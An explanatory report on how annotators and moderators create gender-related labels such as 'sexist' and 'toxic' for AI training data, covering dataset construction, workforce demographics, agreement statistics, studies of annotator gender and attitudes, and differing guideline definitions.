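# How annotators and content moderators shape the gender labels in AI training data

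## How human judgements about gender enter training data

Many AI systems learn from text that people have already judged. Someone reads a comment and decides whether it is sexist, compares two chatbot answers and picks the better one, or reads a sentence and records that the doctor in it is a woman. The recorded decision is called a label, and a person who assigns labels for use as data is called an annotator, or rater. Content moderators make similar judgements, but to decide what users may post on a platform or under a newspaper article. Their decisions also become labels when someone stores them with the comments and trains a model on the result.

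A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, learns what counts as "sexist" largely from the comments that annotators gave that label. If the annotators tended not to label patronising compliments as sexist, the classifier will probably leave them unlabelled too, across far more comments than any group of people could read.

### One comment, from forum to classifier

Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS) is an unusually well-documented dataset of 20,000 English-language comments. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) describe how they built it for a competition among research teams. They illustrate the backhanded compliment with the sentence "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished".

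Before annotators can label a comment, someone has to select it. Kirk and colleagues started from 34 million posts on Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, and 42 million comments from 24 Reddit forums where they expected to find sexism. They cut each collection to one million and chose 10,000 comments from each. A purely random choice would have wasted most of the annotators' time, because abuse of every kind may make up as little as 0.1% to 1% of what people post, and sexism is only part of that. They therefore combined six methods, including searches for sexist keywords and scores from two existing classifiers. One classifier was Perspective, a public tool that rates how toxic a text is, and the other was a sexism detector they had trained on seven older datasets. The delicate-flowers comment contains no insult, so a search for slurs would miss it, and it would more likely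 be selected through the classifier scores. Because those classifiers learned from earlier annotators' judgements, those judgements influence which comments the new annotators see.

Keyword searches also risk favouring the obvious cases, and they are the most common method in the field. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive language and found keyword sampling in 73 of them.

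Three annotators then label the comment. They come from a group of 19 trained freelancers who all identify as women and passed a 200-comment screening test. Their written guidelines define sexist content as open or implied abuse that targets women because of their gender. This includes benevolent sexism, meaning seemingly kind attitudes that confine women to traditional roles. The annotators have to apply this definition even where they disagree with it, an approach known as prescriptive annotation (descriptive annotation asks people for their own view instead).

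The guidelines class the delicate-flowers comment as sexist, but suppose one of the three annotators reads it as a harmless compliment. Many projects would keep the majority label. For the basic question of whether a comment is sexist, EDOS accepts a label only if all three annotators agree, and otherwise an expert decides. The experts were two of the paper's women authors and two of the most experienced annotators. If the expert agrees with the majority, the comment enters the training file as "sexist" with no record there of the disagreement, although the team published the individual annotations separately. Of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in annotators from outside the original group, and nine discarded the contested comments. A project can also record the split as a soft label, which here would be two-thirds "sexist".

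The last step is training, for which Kirk and colleagues set aside 14,000 comments, 24% of them labelled "sexist". The classifier predicts a label for each comment, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the stored labels. The best of the team's own models scored 0.82 on comments held out from training, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the two labels. Those test comments were labelled in the same way as the training comments, so the score measures how well the model reproduces the decisions of this group of annotators and experts. A model would lose points for differing from them, whether or not the difference was justified.

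One ruling among 14,000 barely affects a model, but a consistent pattern of rulings could, especially in the rarer categories. The training set contains only 64 backhanded compliments, so a handful of different decisions would change much of what the classifier learns about them.

The procedure looks much the same in recent work. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in several Arabic dialects, recruited annotators through the online platform Prolific and required them to share the linguistic and cultural background of the comments. Each session covered about 60 comments. The guidelines described eight types of sexism to illustrate the definition, but annotators answered only yes or no to whether a comment was sexist.

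### Labels about content and labels about people

"Sexist", "misogynist" and "toxic" are all judgements about what a text does. In widely used labelling tasks, "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave a discussion, as defined in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). Although the word "toxic" does not refer to gender, the label becomes relevant to gender when the comment is about women, or when men and women differ on what they consider rude.

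Other labels assign a gender to a person. An annotator may record that a biography describes a woman, that "they" in a sentence refers to one particular man, or that the unnamed author of a post is probably female. Annotators can often be factually wrong about these labels, because the person described could say what their gender is. Whether the delicate-flowers comment is sexist can't be settled that way, because the answer depends on the definition of sexism and on who applies it.

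Judging whether a message is sexist often depends on first judging the gender of its target. The EDOS definition covers abuse of women, so an annotator who meets an insult aimed at a user called "Alex" has to decide whether Alex is a woman before deciding whether the insult counts. The dataset records the decision about sexism but not the guess about Alex's gender.

### Where the labels enter a language model

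Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn first from enormous amounts of text that nobody has labelled. Human labels come in at four main points:

- Developers train filters on labelled examples and use them to remove unwanted material from the training text.
- They train safety classifiers in the same way, to check users' requests and the model's answers.
- Annotators write or correct example answers, which the model learns to imitate.
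- Raters compare two answers and record which they prefer, and these preference labels train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during further training.

According to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), raters who compare answers judge them on tone, ethical norms and harm as well as accuracy. A rater who picks the second answer because the first is condescending to women has made a judgement about gender, but the label records only which answer the rater chose.

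### Who does the judging

The people who produce labels work under very different arrangements. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from the German government's development agency GIZ, places them along a range from loose to formal employment. At the loose end, crowd workers take small tasks from online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Clickworker as independent contractors, usually for a fee per task and mostly without training. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and Teleperformance employ staff in offices, often on short contracts and under close supervision. Technology companies also keep small in-house teams for sensitive material. Outsourcing also happens in richer countries. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* drew on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whom contractors employ to work on big technology companies' products.

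Academic datasets on sexism use some of the same crowd platforms, but also rely on experts and students. Kirk and colleagues chose trained annotators over crowd workers after pilot tests showed a marked difference in quality and consistency. Three doctoral students, two women and a man, labelled the Chinese comments in *SWSR* (2021). Wang and colleagues argue that small, hand-picked groups suit projects that need everyone to apply one definition, while large crowds suit projects that need a range of opinion, provided somebody checks that the crowd is diverse.

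Professional moderators sometimes do the labelling themselves. *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022) aimed to capture the judgements moderators make in their everyday work. Its annotators were seven experienced moderators and one of the paper's authors, five women and three men in all, and three of them judged each round of 100 postings. Volunteer moderators on sites such as Reddit rarely set out to produce data, but a record of what they removed can serve as labels. Most of the largest datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, those with millions of entries, pair comments with the host platform's moderation decisions.

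There is no reliable worldwide figure for the share of women in this workforce, and national figures differ on whether most workers are women. In the United States, Oxford Economics surveyed 914 annotators and found that 58% were women and 39% men. The data company Scale AI commissioned the report, and all the respondents worked on its platform Outlier, so the result describes one company's workers. In Egypt, *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that 484 of 636 platform workers, or 76%, were men. The women worked 11.5 hours a week on the platforms and the men 12.7, so women's share of the work is probably slightly smaller than their share of the workers. For India, *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI*, in The Week, repeats a newspaper's statement that women make up half or more of the workforce, which is weaker evidence than a survey.

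The contrast between the United States and Egypt fits older research. Goyal and colleagues cite a finding that women were the majority of crowd workers in the United States and a minority in most other countries. Raymond and colleagues cite a 2018 International Labour Organization report, based on 3,500 workers in 75 countries, which found that one in five workers in developing countries was a woman. Where a company sends its labelling work may therefore change the gender balance of the people doing it. But these surveys cover all kinds of data workers, including people who transcribe audio or tag images, and none reports separately on those who judge sexism. The gender balance of a particular dataset's annotators can be known only if its makers report it, and just 33 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues reported their annotators' gender.

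### Measuring agreement

Annotators who follow the same instructions can still apply labels very differently. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) examined EXIST 2024, a collection of tweets each labelled by six annotators. Among the 348 people who labelled the English tweets, the share of tweets a person labelled sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%. Some of that range may come from the tweets themselves, because each group of six saw a different set. On average, annotators matched their own group's majority label 84.7% of the time, but this figure is inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

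Percentages of this kind mislead for another reason, which a small invented example shows. Two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 comments:

| | B: sexist | B: not sexist | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sexist | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| A: not sexist | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total for B | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two annotators both label 5 of the 100 comments sexist and 80 not sexist, so their raw agreement is 85%. But of the 20 comments that at least one of them called sexist, they agreed on only 5. Most of their agreement comes from comments that neither found sexist, and two people who usually answer "not sexist" will often agree by chance.

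Cohen's kappa corrects for that luck. If A and B handed out their labels at random but kept their totals, both would say "sexist" on 0.13 × 0.12 = 0.0156 of the comments and both would say "not sexist" on 0.87 × 0.88 = 0.7656. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.7812. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188 ≈ 0.31

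A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If B had marked every comment "not sexist" without reading any, raw agreement with A would have risen to 87%, but kappa would have fallen to 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the rarer label is. If the annotators still disagreed on 15 comments but agreed that 42 were sexist and 43 were harmless, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would rise to 0.70. Researchers sample comments in ways that raise the share of sexist ones, so two datasets can have different kappas even if their annotators disagreed equally often.

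Published agreement figures need careful reading. *SWSR* reports 82.3% agreement on whether a comment is sexist, with 71.8% for the sexist class and 96.1% for the non-sexist class, and gives Cohen's kappa as its measure. Kappa has a single value for a yes-or-no question, so separate figures for the two classes suggest something closer to raw agreement.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two people who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and allows for missing labels, which matters when each person sees only a small part of the data. It can also handle ordered scales, so that a disagreement between "mildly sexist" and "very sexist" counts for less than one between "not sexist" and "very sexist". Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Much as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement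 no better than chance. For the 100 comments above, alpha is about 0.32.

Actual agreement can be far lower. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) took comments from EDOS and an older misogyny dataset, gave crowd workers in the United Kingdom the relevant parts of the original guidelines, and collected up to 23 labels per comment. Alpha among the crowd workers was 0.02, barely above chance. Their majority labels agreed with the original labels more than the workers agreed with one another, probably because some individual differences cancel out in a vote. The low alpha could reflect carelessness or different views of what sexism is.

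## Whether annotators' gender and beliefs change their labels

If the crowd workers' low agreement comes from different views of what sexism is, knowing something about the workers should help to predict their labels. Researchers have mostly tested gender and social attitudes. The measured differences between women's and men's labels are small, and their direction changes from study to study, even though the comments in sexism datasets mostly target women. Attitudes have shown stronger links with labels, but that evidence is also inconsistent and comes from small groups of crowd workers.

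### Women and men rating toxicity

*Like trainer, like bot?*, an early study by Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), examined toxicity in general rather than sexism, using 100,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a five-step scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Of the workers, 28.6% were women, 55.6% were men, and the rest gave another answer or none.

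On average, women rated comments 0.043 points less toxic than men did. That gap is tiny if each step of the scale counts as one point, but it is statistically reliable because there were so many ratings. Women also agreed with one another slightly less than men did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 against 0.494.

To find out whether such differences carry over into a model, Binns and colleagues trained ten classifiers on women's ratings, ten on men's and ten on an even mix. They tested the classifiers on new comments, treating either women's or men's ratings as correct. The table gives the classifiers' sensitivity, the share of comments rated toxic that they also marked as toxic.

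| | Tested on women's ratings | Tested on men's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Trained on men's ratings | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The classifiers reproduced men's judgements of toxicity slightly better than women's, whether they were trained on men's ratings or women's. Testing on women's ratings instead of men's lowered sensitivity by 0.04 in both cases, while training on women's ratings instead of men's changed it by only 0.01.

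The classifiers had lower sensitivity on women's labels, missing 57 or 58 of every 100 comments that women rated toxic, compared with 53 or 54 of every 100 that men rated toxic. These misses are false negatives, but Binns and colleagues describe the problem as one of false positives, in which the classifiers more often flagged comments that women had found acceptable. False positives would have lowered specificity, the share of acceptable comments that a classifier leaves alone, and the paper reports no gender gap in that measure. On a platform that used one of these classifiers, women would more likely be harmed by abuse that stays up than by the removal of harmless comments.

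Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers built the ratings. They gave each comment ten ratings from women by drawing at random, with repeats allowed, from the women who had rated it. Only about three women had rated a typical comment, compared with five or six men, so the ten ratings often repeated the opinions of very few people. An average based on three people is noisier than one based on six, and a classifier can't learn to predict noise. The mixed classifiers, whose training ratings could come from any annotator, had the highest sensitivity on every set of test ratings.

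The classifiers also gave each word or pair of words a weight for how strongly it counted towards a "toxic" result. The most heavily weighted terms were largely the same whether the classifiers were trained on men's or women's ratings, though they tended to have more weight in those trained on men's. Binns and colleagues chose to compare annotators by gender partly because it let them draw equally large groups, and they warn against general conclusions about gender and offence.

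### Women and men judging comments about women

*Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* (Wojatzki et al., 2018) examined whether women and men judge comments about women differently. In the study, 40 women and 40 men rated how hateful 400 German statements about women were and recorded whether they agreed with each one. Women and men judged the extreme cases consistently. Participants rarely rated a statement as hateful if they agreed with it.

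That result suggests how gender could affect labels indirectly. Someone who believes that women are naturally worse at leading companies may read a comment saying so as fact. If more men than women hold the belief, more men will leave the comment unlabelled, but a woman who holds it may leave it unlabelled too. Consistency is also easiest to achieve on extreme cases, so a finding about them doesn't show how annotators label borderline comments.

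Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) did find a gender difference in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, but only under some conditions. They recruited 109 crowd workers in the United States, 44 women and 65 men, to label tweets that mentioned one of seven authors, journalists and activists. The researchers had first labelled 14,000 such tweets themselves, and a specialist in discrimination and media law made the final decisions. They judged only 50 to be misogynistic or sexist hate speech, and combined these with 90 harmless ones for the experiment.

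Each worker first labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not. Women tagged 42.4% of their tweets as hate speech and men 31.4%, a statistically significant difference. The experts tagged about 36%. Women agreed with the experts on 63.1% of tweets and men on 65.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women apparently had a lower threshold for calling something hate speech, so by the experts' standard they made different mistakes from men, but about as many.

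In a second round the workers labelled 15 other tweets, this time choosing among five types of hate speech or "not hate speech". The gender difference in tagging was no longer statistically significant. Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that the first round lacked specific categories and examples, so women and men had more room to apply their own ideas. More detailed instructions may well have narrowed the gap. But every worker did the rounds in the same order and saw different tweets in each, so practice or the choice of tweets could also explain the change.

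Women gave slightly lower toxicity ratings than men on Wikipedia but applied the hate speech label more often on Twitter. The tasks differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ. Women might be more alert than men to hostility towards women but no more sensitive to general rudeness, but nobody in these two studies labelled both kinds of material.

### Attitudes towards women, authority and equality

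Hettiachchi and colleagues also gave their workers a standard questionnaire on sexist attitudes that scores hostile and benevolent sexism separately. Workers with higher benevolent sexism scores tagged more tweets as hate speech. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no relationship, was 0.34 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. Hostile sexism had little relation to tagging, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.13.

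People with sexist attitudes found more hate speech against women, possibly because benevolent sexism includes the belief that women need protection, and a person who believes this may react strongly to any attack on a woman. In the first round, right-leaning workers tagged 41.5% of tweets and left-leaning workers 28.9%. The left-leaning workers agreed with the experts more often, on 70.3% of tweets compared with 62.6% for the right-leaning workers.

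Another possible explanation is that some workers weren't paying much attention. A person who clicks through a questionnaire agreeing with most statements could get a high benevolent sexism score, and might tag tweets just as freely. This would fit with two other results: workers with higher benevolent sexism scores agreed less with the experts, and workers who scored higher on conscientiousness tagged fewer tweets in the second round (a correlation of −0.48). The researchers excluded nine people who failed attention checks, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

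Interviews with nine other workers suggest that political beliefs matter in ways these questionnaires would miss. Several brought up free speech. One said that people in America should be able to say things even if they are offensive, and another saw "hate speech" as a pretext for censorship. People with views like these are less likely to apply the label, whatever they think about women. One worker also said that his answer might depend on his mood that day, so even one person's labels may vary.

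The most detailed test of attitudes is in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, the study in which the crowd workers' alpha was only 0.02. Its 43 annotators, 19 women and 24 men, relabelled 1,600 comments and filled in questionnaires on three attitudes:

- **Right-wing authoritarianism** is a preference for tradition and established authority.
- **Social dominance orientation** is the belief that some groups naturally rank above others.
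- **Hostile neosexism** includes the belief that feminism has put men at an unfair disadvantage.

The researchers then used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the separate contribution of each characteristic, to predict whether an annotator would label a comment as sexist or misogynistic. The model gave each annotator their own baseline, because many labels from one person provide less information than the same number from many people. The 43 annotators produced roughly 29,000 labels, but for questions about gender and attitudes the sample is still 43 people.

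The table below converts the main estimates into odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 3.2 would raise the chance to about 52%. The ranges come from the standard errors in the paper.

| Annotator | Compared with | Odds of "sexist" multiplied by | 95% range | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
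|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| High authoritarianism | Moderate | 13.6 | 2.1 to 89 | 0.006 | 0.039 |
| Very high authoritarianism | Moderate | 2.1 | 0.2 to 22 | 0.548 | 0.822 |
| High social dominance | Moderate | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| High neosexism | Moderate | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.69 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Men labelled significantly more comments as sexist than women did, the opposite of what Hettiachchi and colleagues found. Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the characteristic made no difference, is below 0.05. But the regression produced nine p-values, and nine independent tests have about a 37% chance of giving at least one below 0.05 by luck.

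The adjusted values correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. Gender had the fourth smallest p-value, so its adjusted value is 0.032 × 9/4 = 0.072 (the paper's 0.073 presumably comes from unrounded figures), which is no longer significant. High social dominance had the third smallest, which gives 0.013 × 9/3 = 0.039. The two smaller p-values are also adjusted to 0.039, because the method never gives a smaller p-value a larger adjusted value.

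The study had too few annotators to establish a gender effect or rule one out. The range for gender includes both almost no difference and a ninefold difference in the odds. The adjusted values for gender and attitudes, 0.073 and 0.039, are also fairly close, so the results do not show that attitudes made a difference while gender made none.

Earlier psychological research offers a plausible explanation for the attitude results. It connects authoritarianism with benevolent sexism, which might make people quicker to object to crude language about women. It also connects social dominance and neosexism with hostile sexism, and people who share the hostility in a comment may see nothing wrong with it. This last point fits what Wojatzki and colleagues found about agreement.

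There are several reasons to be cautious about this result, though. Annotators with very high authoritarianism should have shown at least as strong an effect as those with high authoritarianism, but their estimate was much smaller and far from significant. The estimated effect of high authoritarianism ranges from 2 to 89, so its size is practically unknown. Careless answers could also have distorted the results, because a person who answers "sexist" to most comments without reading them looks the same in this analysis as a very sensitive annotator. The questionnaire answers may be unreliable too. Of the 43 workers, 18 described themselves as bisexual, a far higher share than in the general population, and the paper warns that crowd workers on this platform may give false personal information.

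The research group's own pilot study, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), adds to the doubt. In it, 41 crowd workers relabelled 400 comments from EDOS. Their labels were not significantly related to either authoritarianism or social dominance. Workers with higher social dominance scores tended to label more comments as sexist (correlation 0.42), whereas such workers labelled fewer in the larger study. Women tended to label fewer comments as sexist than the other workers did, as in the larger study, but this result was not significant either (p = 0.08).

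Across the three studies, the best-supported finding is that annotators with traditional or protective attitudes towards women apply the label more readily. Hettiachchi and colleagues found this for benevolent sexism, and the larger relabelling study found something similar for authoritarianism. The evidence that hostile attitudes make annotators more lenient is weaker, because hostile sexism had almost no relation to the labels on Twitter and the pilot study's result for social dominance was in the opposite direction.

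Religious belief may matter as well. Almanea and Poesio (2022), in *ArMIS*, collected Arabic tweets about women at a time when Saudi Arabia was debating reforms such as allowing women to drive. Three annotators labelled 964 of them as misogynistic or not: a woman who described her Islamic beliefs as liberal, a woman who described hers as moderate, and a conservative man. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was as follows:

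| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Liberal woman and moderate woman | 0.572 |
| Moderate woman and conservative man | 0.552 |
| Liberal woman and conservative man | 0.444 |

The moderate woman agreed with the conservative man almost as often as with the liberal woman, which suggests that gender wasn't the main influence. Agreement was lowest between the liberal woman and the conservative man, whose beliefs were furthest apart. This fits Almanea and Poesio's view that beliefs affect the labels. But the only man was also the only conservative, so the comparison can't fully separate gender from belief. With only one person for each position, it can't separate either of them from personal habit.

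### Why a group average says little about one annotator

Even if women tag more tweets as hate speech than men on average, a particular woman may not tag more than a particular man. Assuming that she will is an example of the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of treating a fact about a group as if it were a fact about each member.

In the Twitter experiment, a worker's gender was an unreliable guide to what share of tweets they tagged. Women tagged a larger share than men, by 11 percentage points on average. But the test statistic that Hettiachchi and colleagues report implies that a randomly chosen woman would have tagged a larger share than a randomly chosen man only about 65% of the time (counting ties as half). The 11-point difference also looks modest beside the spread among the individual EXIST annotators described earlier.

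In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual people's labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their basic model used one shared language model to process the comments and a separate final layer for each annotator to learn that person's labelling habits. They then added layers for groups, so that the model could, for example, use what it learned from women's labels to predict each woman's labels. In a third version, they shuffled the annotators among the groups at random to check whether any improvement came from the group information or just from the larger model.

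Adding annotators' gender to the model made no significant difference to how well it predicted their labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, the basic model scored 62.2 for women's labels, the version with gender 62.3, and the version with shuffled groups 62.4. For men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. There were only 23 non-binary annotators, too few for a reliable result. Adding age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly help either.

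This doesn't prove that gender has no influence on labels. The basic model had already been trained on an average of about 22 labels from each annotator, so adding the annotator's gender may have done little to improve its predictions. Gender could still help predict a new annotator's labels. The comments also covered every kind of toxicity, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect information about annotators' groups to help more when the comments are about those groups.

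*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* describes a similar test on comments about women that also included annotators' attitudes. The researchers trained language models to predict each annotator's label, with or without a short description of the annotator's demographics and attitudes. The description raised the score of Flan-T5, the best-performing model in this comparison, from 63.8 to 65.8, but scores varied by almost two points between runs, so the gain could be chance. The same kind of description lowered Llama 3's score from 50.3 to 43.4. The paper concludes that attitude information can help if it is brief and well structured, but these results are too inconsistent to show that it does so reliably.

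### Recruiting annotators from the targeted group

Some projects recruit annotators from the group the abuse targets, as EDOS did by employing only women. The usual argument is that people who have experienced a form of abuse recognise versions of it that outsiders miss, especially stereotypes and small slights. If so, a mixed group of annotators will overlook some sexism, and a majority vote may overrule the women who noticed it.

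The largest direct test of the idea concerns other groups. Goyal and colleagues had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. The comments came in equal parts from a sample about African Americans, a sample about LGBTQ people, and comments that mentioned neither group. Five people from each pool rated each comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

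On average, the pools differed very little. The odds that a control rater would judge a comment toxic were 0.957 times those for an LGBTQ rater, so if an LGBTQ rater had a 20% chance of calling a comment toxic, a control rater would have about a 19.3% chance. The difference between the control and African American pools was even smaller and not statistically significant. The gaps were larger for some labels, particularly threats, where the control raters' odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ raters and 0.71 times those of the African American raters. But control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to label a comment an insult.

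The pools' ratings differed more on some individual comments than they did on average. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since two groups of five people from the same pool would sometimes differ by that much too. But chance alone wouldn't obviously explain why 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about 49% of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly.

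The differences also went in both directions. Among the comments with large gaps, the control pool rated 7.2% as toxic and the African American pool only 4.5%. People from a targeted group may recognise insults that others miss, but also harmless talk within the group that others mistake for insults. Changing the raters could therefore change which comments are labelled "toxic" while leaving the total almost the same. Most of the studies of women and men compare averages, which would miss much of this effect.

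Goyal and colleagues' results support recruiting annotators from the group the comments are about, but they give only indirect evidence about gender. The LGBTQ pool combined people defined by sexual orientation with people defined by gender identity, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of being transgender or non-binary. It also didn't set up separate pools of women and men.

An older study, *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (Waseem, 2016), tested the effect of annotators' commitment and knowledge rather than their membership of a targeted group. It compared feminist and anti-racism activists with ordinary crowd workers on 6,909 tweets. The activists labelled fewer tweets as sexist (13.1%) than the crowd workers' majority vote did (19.0%). When the crowd workers were unanimous, the share labelled sexist fell to 14.0%, and their agreement with the activists rose from a kappa of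 0.34 to 0.70.

Only the activists could skip tweets they were unsure about. The crowd workers never saw the skipped tweets, so this doesn't explain why the crowd workers applied the label more often to the tweets that both groups judged. Crowd workers also marked more of the relabelled EDOS comments as sexist, with a majority vote for 406 of 1,200, against 299 in the original labels from trained women annotators. Neither difference can be attributed to gender, because Waseem did not compare women with men, and the EDOS annotators differed from the crowd workers in training as well as gender.

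Waseem also found that models trained on the activists' labels scored higher, at about 91 out of 100 against 84 for those trained on the crowd workers' labels. This is weak evidence that the activists' labels were more accurate, because he trained and tested each model on the same group's labels. The activists had marked more tweets as neither racist nor sexist, which made their labels easier to predict. A model that labeled every tweet as neither would have scored 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowd workers', a gap almost as large as the one between the trained models.

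Activists and other annotators who know a great deal about sexism may still misread the way another community talks. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which a classifier trained on expert-labelled tweets flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in language associated with white Americans. An all-women pool of annotators could make the same mistake if most of them come from similar backgrounds.

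The case for recruiting women to label sexism is plausible but not well tested. If it is right, women's and men's labels should differ most on subtle material such as the delicate-flowers comment, but most of the gender results above come from subtle and blatant comments combined. The right measure of success is also unclear. Women and men agreed with the experts about equally often in the Twitter experiment, but if women notice things that other people miss, agreement with a panel of experts may be the wrong standard.

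A project's organisers may also recruit women because they think the people a rule is meant to protect should help decide how it applies, even if measurements show no difference between women's and men's labels. But women differ from one another in politics, religion and attitudes to sexism, so hiring only women doesn't settle whose views the labels represent. In the ArMIS data, the two women agreed with each other only slightly more than one of them agreed with the man.

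Selecting annotators by attitude instead would create a different problem. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that project managers could use their findings to choose workers whose labels match those of experts. On their data, that would favour left-leaning workers with low benevolent sexism scores. The labels would probably become more consistent, but partly because people who disagree with the experts would be left out. The researchers recognise some of this risk. They warn that selecting people by demographic group without evidence could introduce further bias, and they recommend recruiting a diverse crowd.

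## How written guidelines decide what counts as sexist

Annotators normally read written guidelines before they start. The guidelines settle questions that annotators might otherwise answer for themselves, such as whether a compliment can be sexist or whether a man can be the target of sexism. Guideline writers disagree on these points, so the same comment can be labeled sexist in one dataset and harmless in another, even if every annotator follows the instructions perfectly.

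### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Annotators following a prescriptive guideline answer a question like "Does this comment meet the definition below?", while those following a descriptive one answer a question like "Do you think this comment is sexist?" Röttger and colleagues proposed the two terms in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022) and argued that dataset makers should openly choose one or the other.

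Suppose two of three annotators label a joke about women drivers as sexist. In a prescriptive project, either the third annotator has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the organisers will try to fix the problem. In a descriptive project, nobody is wrong, and the disagreement is a small piece of evidence about how people see such jokes.

Prescriptive data suits a platform that wants a classifier to apply its rule to everyone in the same way. Descriptive data suits a researcher who wants to know how far opinions differ, or a developer who wants to predict how different readers will react. Using one kind as if it were the other causes problems. If annotators had to apply a given definition, high agreement among them doesn't show that the public shares it. The majority opinion of a few crowd workers shouldn't be treated as a policy either, because nobody chose it as one.

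Some projects combine a written definition with annotators' own judgement. For *BiaSWE*, Kukk, Petrelli and colleagues (2025) had seven experts from universities and civil society groups label 450 posts from the Swedish forum Flashback. The experts used a written definition to decide whether a post was misogynistic, but scored its severity from 1 to 10 with no guidance except to trust their own judgement. On 91% of the posts with at least two scores, the highest and lowest were no more than three points apart. Two people picking scores at random would come that close 58% of the time, so the experts shared some sense of severity.

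The experts shared a definition but still disagreed about some posts. For 139 posts (31%), every expert who saw the post called it misogynistic, and for 243 (54%), at least one did. The share of posts counted as misogynistic therefore depends on how many votes a user of the data requires.

### Six definitions

Along with EDOS and the Swedish project, four other projects show how much the wording of guidelines varies. Guest, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) trained six people to label Reddit discussions for *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny*. Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski wrote a seventeen-page codebook for Danish posts from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit for *Annotating Online Misogyny*. The two newest datasets cover places that earlier work mostly neglected. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria for *GENDIS*,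 with three local annotators in each country. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with local organisations to label 3,022 messages in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili.

| Guidelines | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (EDOS) | Sexist | "any abuse, implicit or explicit, that is directed towards women based on their gender" |
| Guest and colleagues | Misogynistic | Content that "directs abuse at women or a closely related gendered group", such as feminists |
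| Zeinert and colleagues | Sexist (misogyny) | Prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination, "typically against women" |
| Kukk and colleagues | Misogynistic | Hatred, contempt, prejudice, control or oppression of women, and "going against the idea of feminism" |
| Koch and colleagues | Gender negative | Harmful, stereotyping or demeaning uses of any gender |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gender-based violence | Harm to women, girls and "other vulnerable gender or sexual identities" |

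A label's name does not reliably indicate what it covers. Kirk and colleagues define misogyny as expressions of hate, which makes it narrower than their broad definition of sexism. But they point out that Zeinert and colleagues use "misogyny" for something that is, in practice, very close to that broad definition. Merging datasets by matching label names will therefore combine data labeled under different rules.

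### Who can be a target

EDOS defines a comment that abuses men for being men as "not sexist", so that label includes some abusive comments. Koch and colleagues give "Men are trash" as an example of a negative comment, and the Danish codebook puts sexism against men in a separate category called "others". Kirk and colleagues also asked EDOS annotators to flag abuse aimed mainly at other groups, such as racism or antisemitism. A majority of annotators flagged 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist comments, or about 14%.

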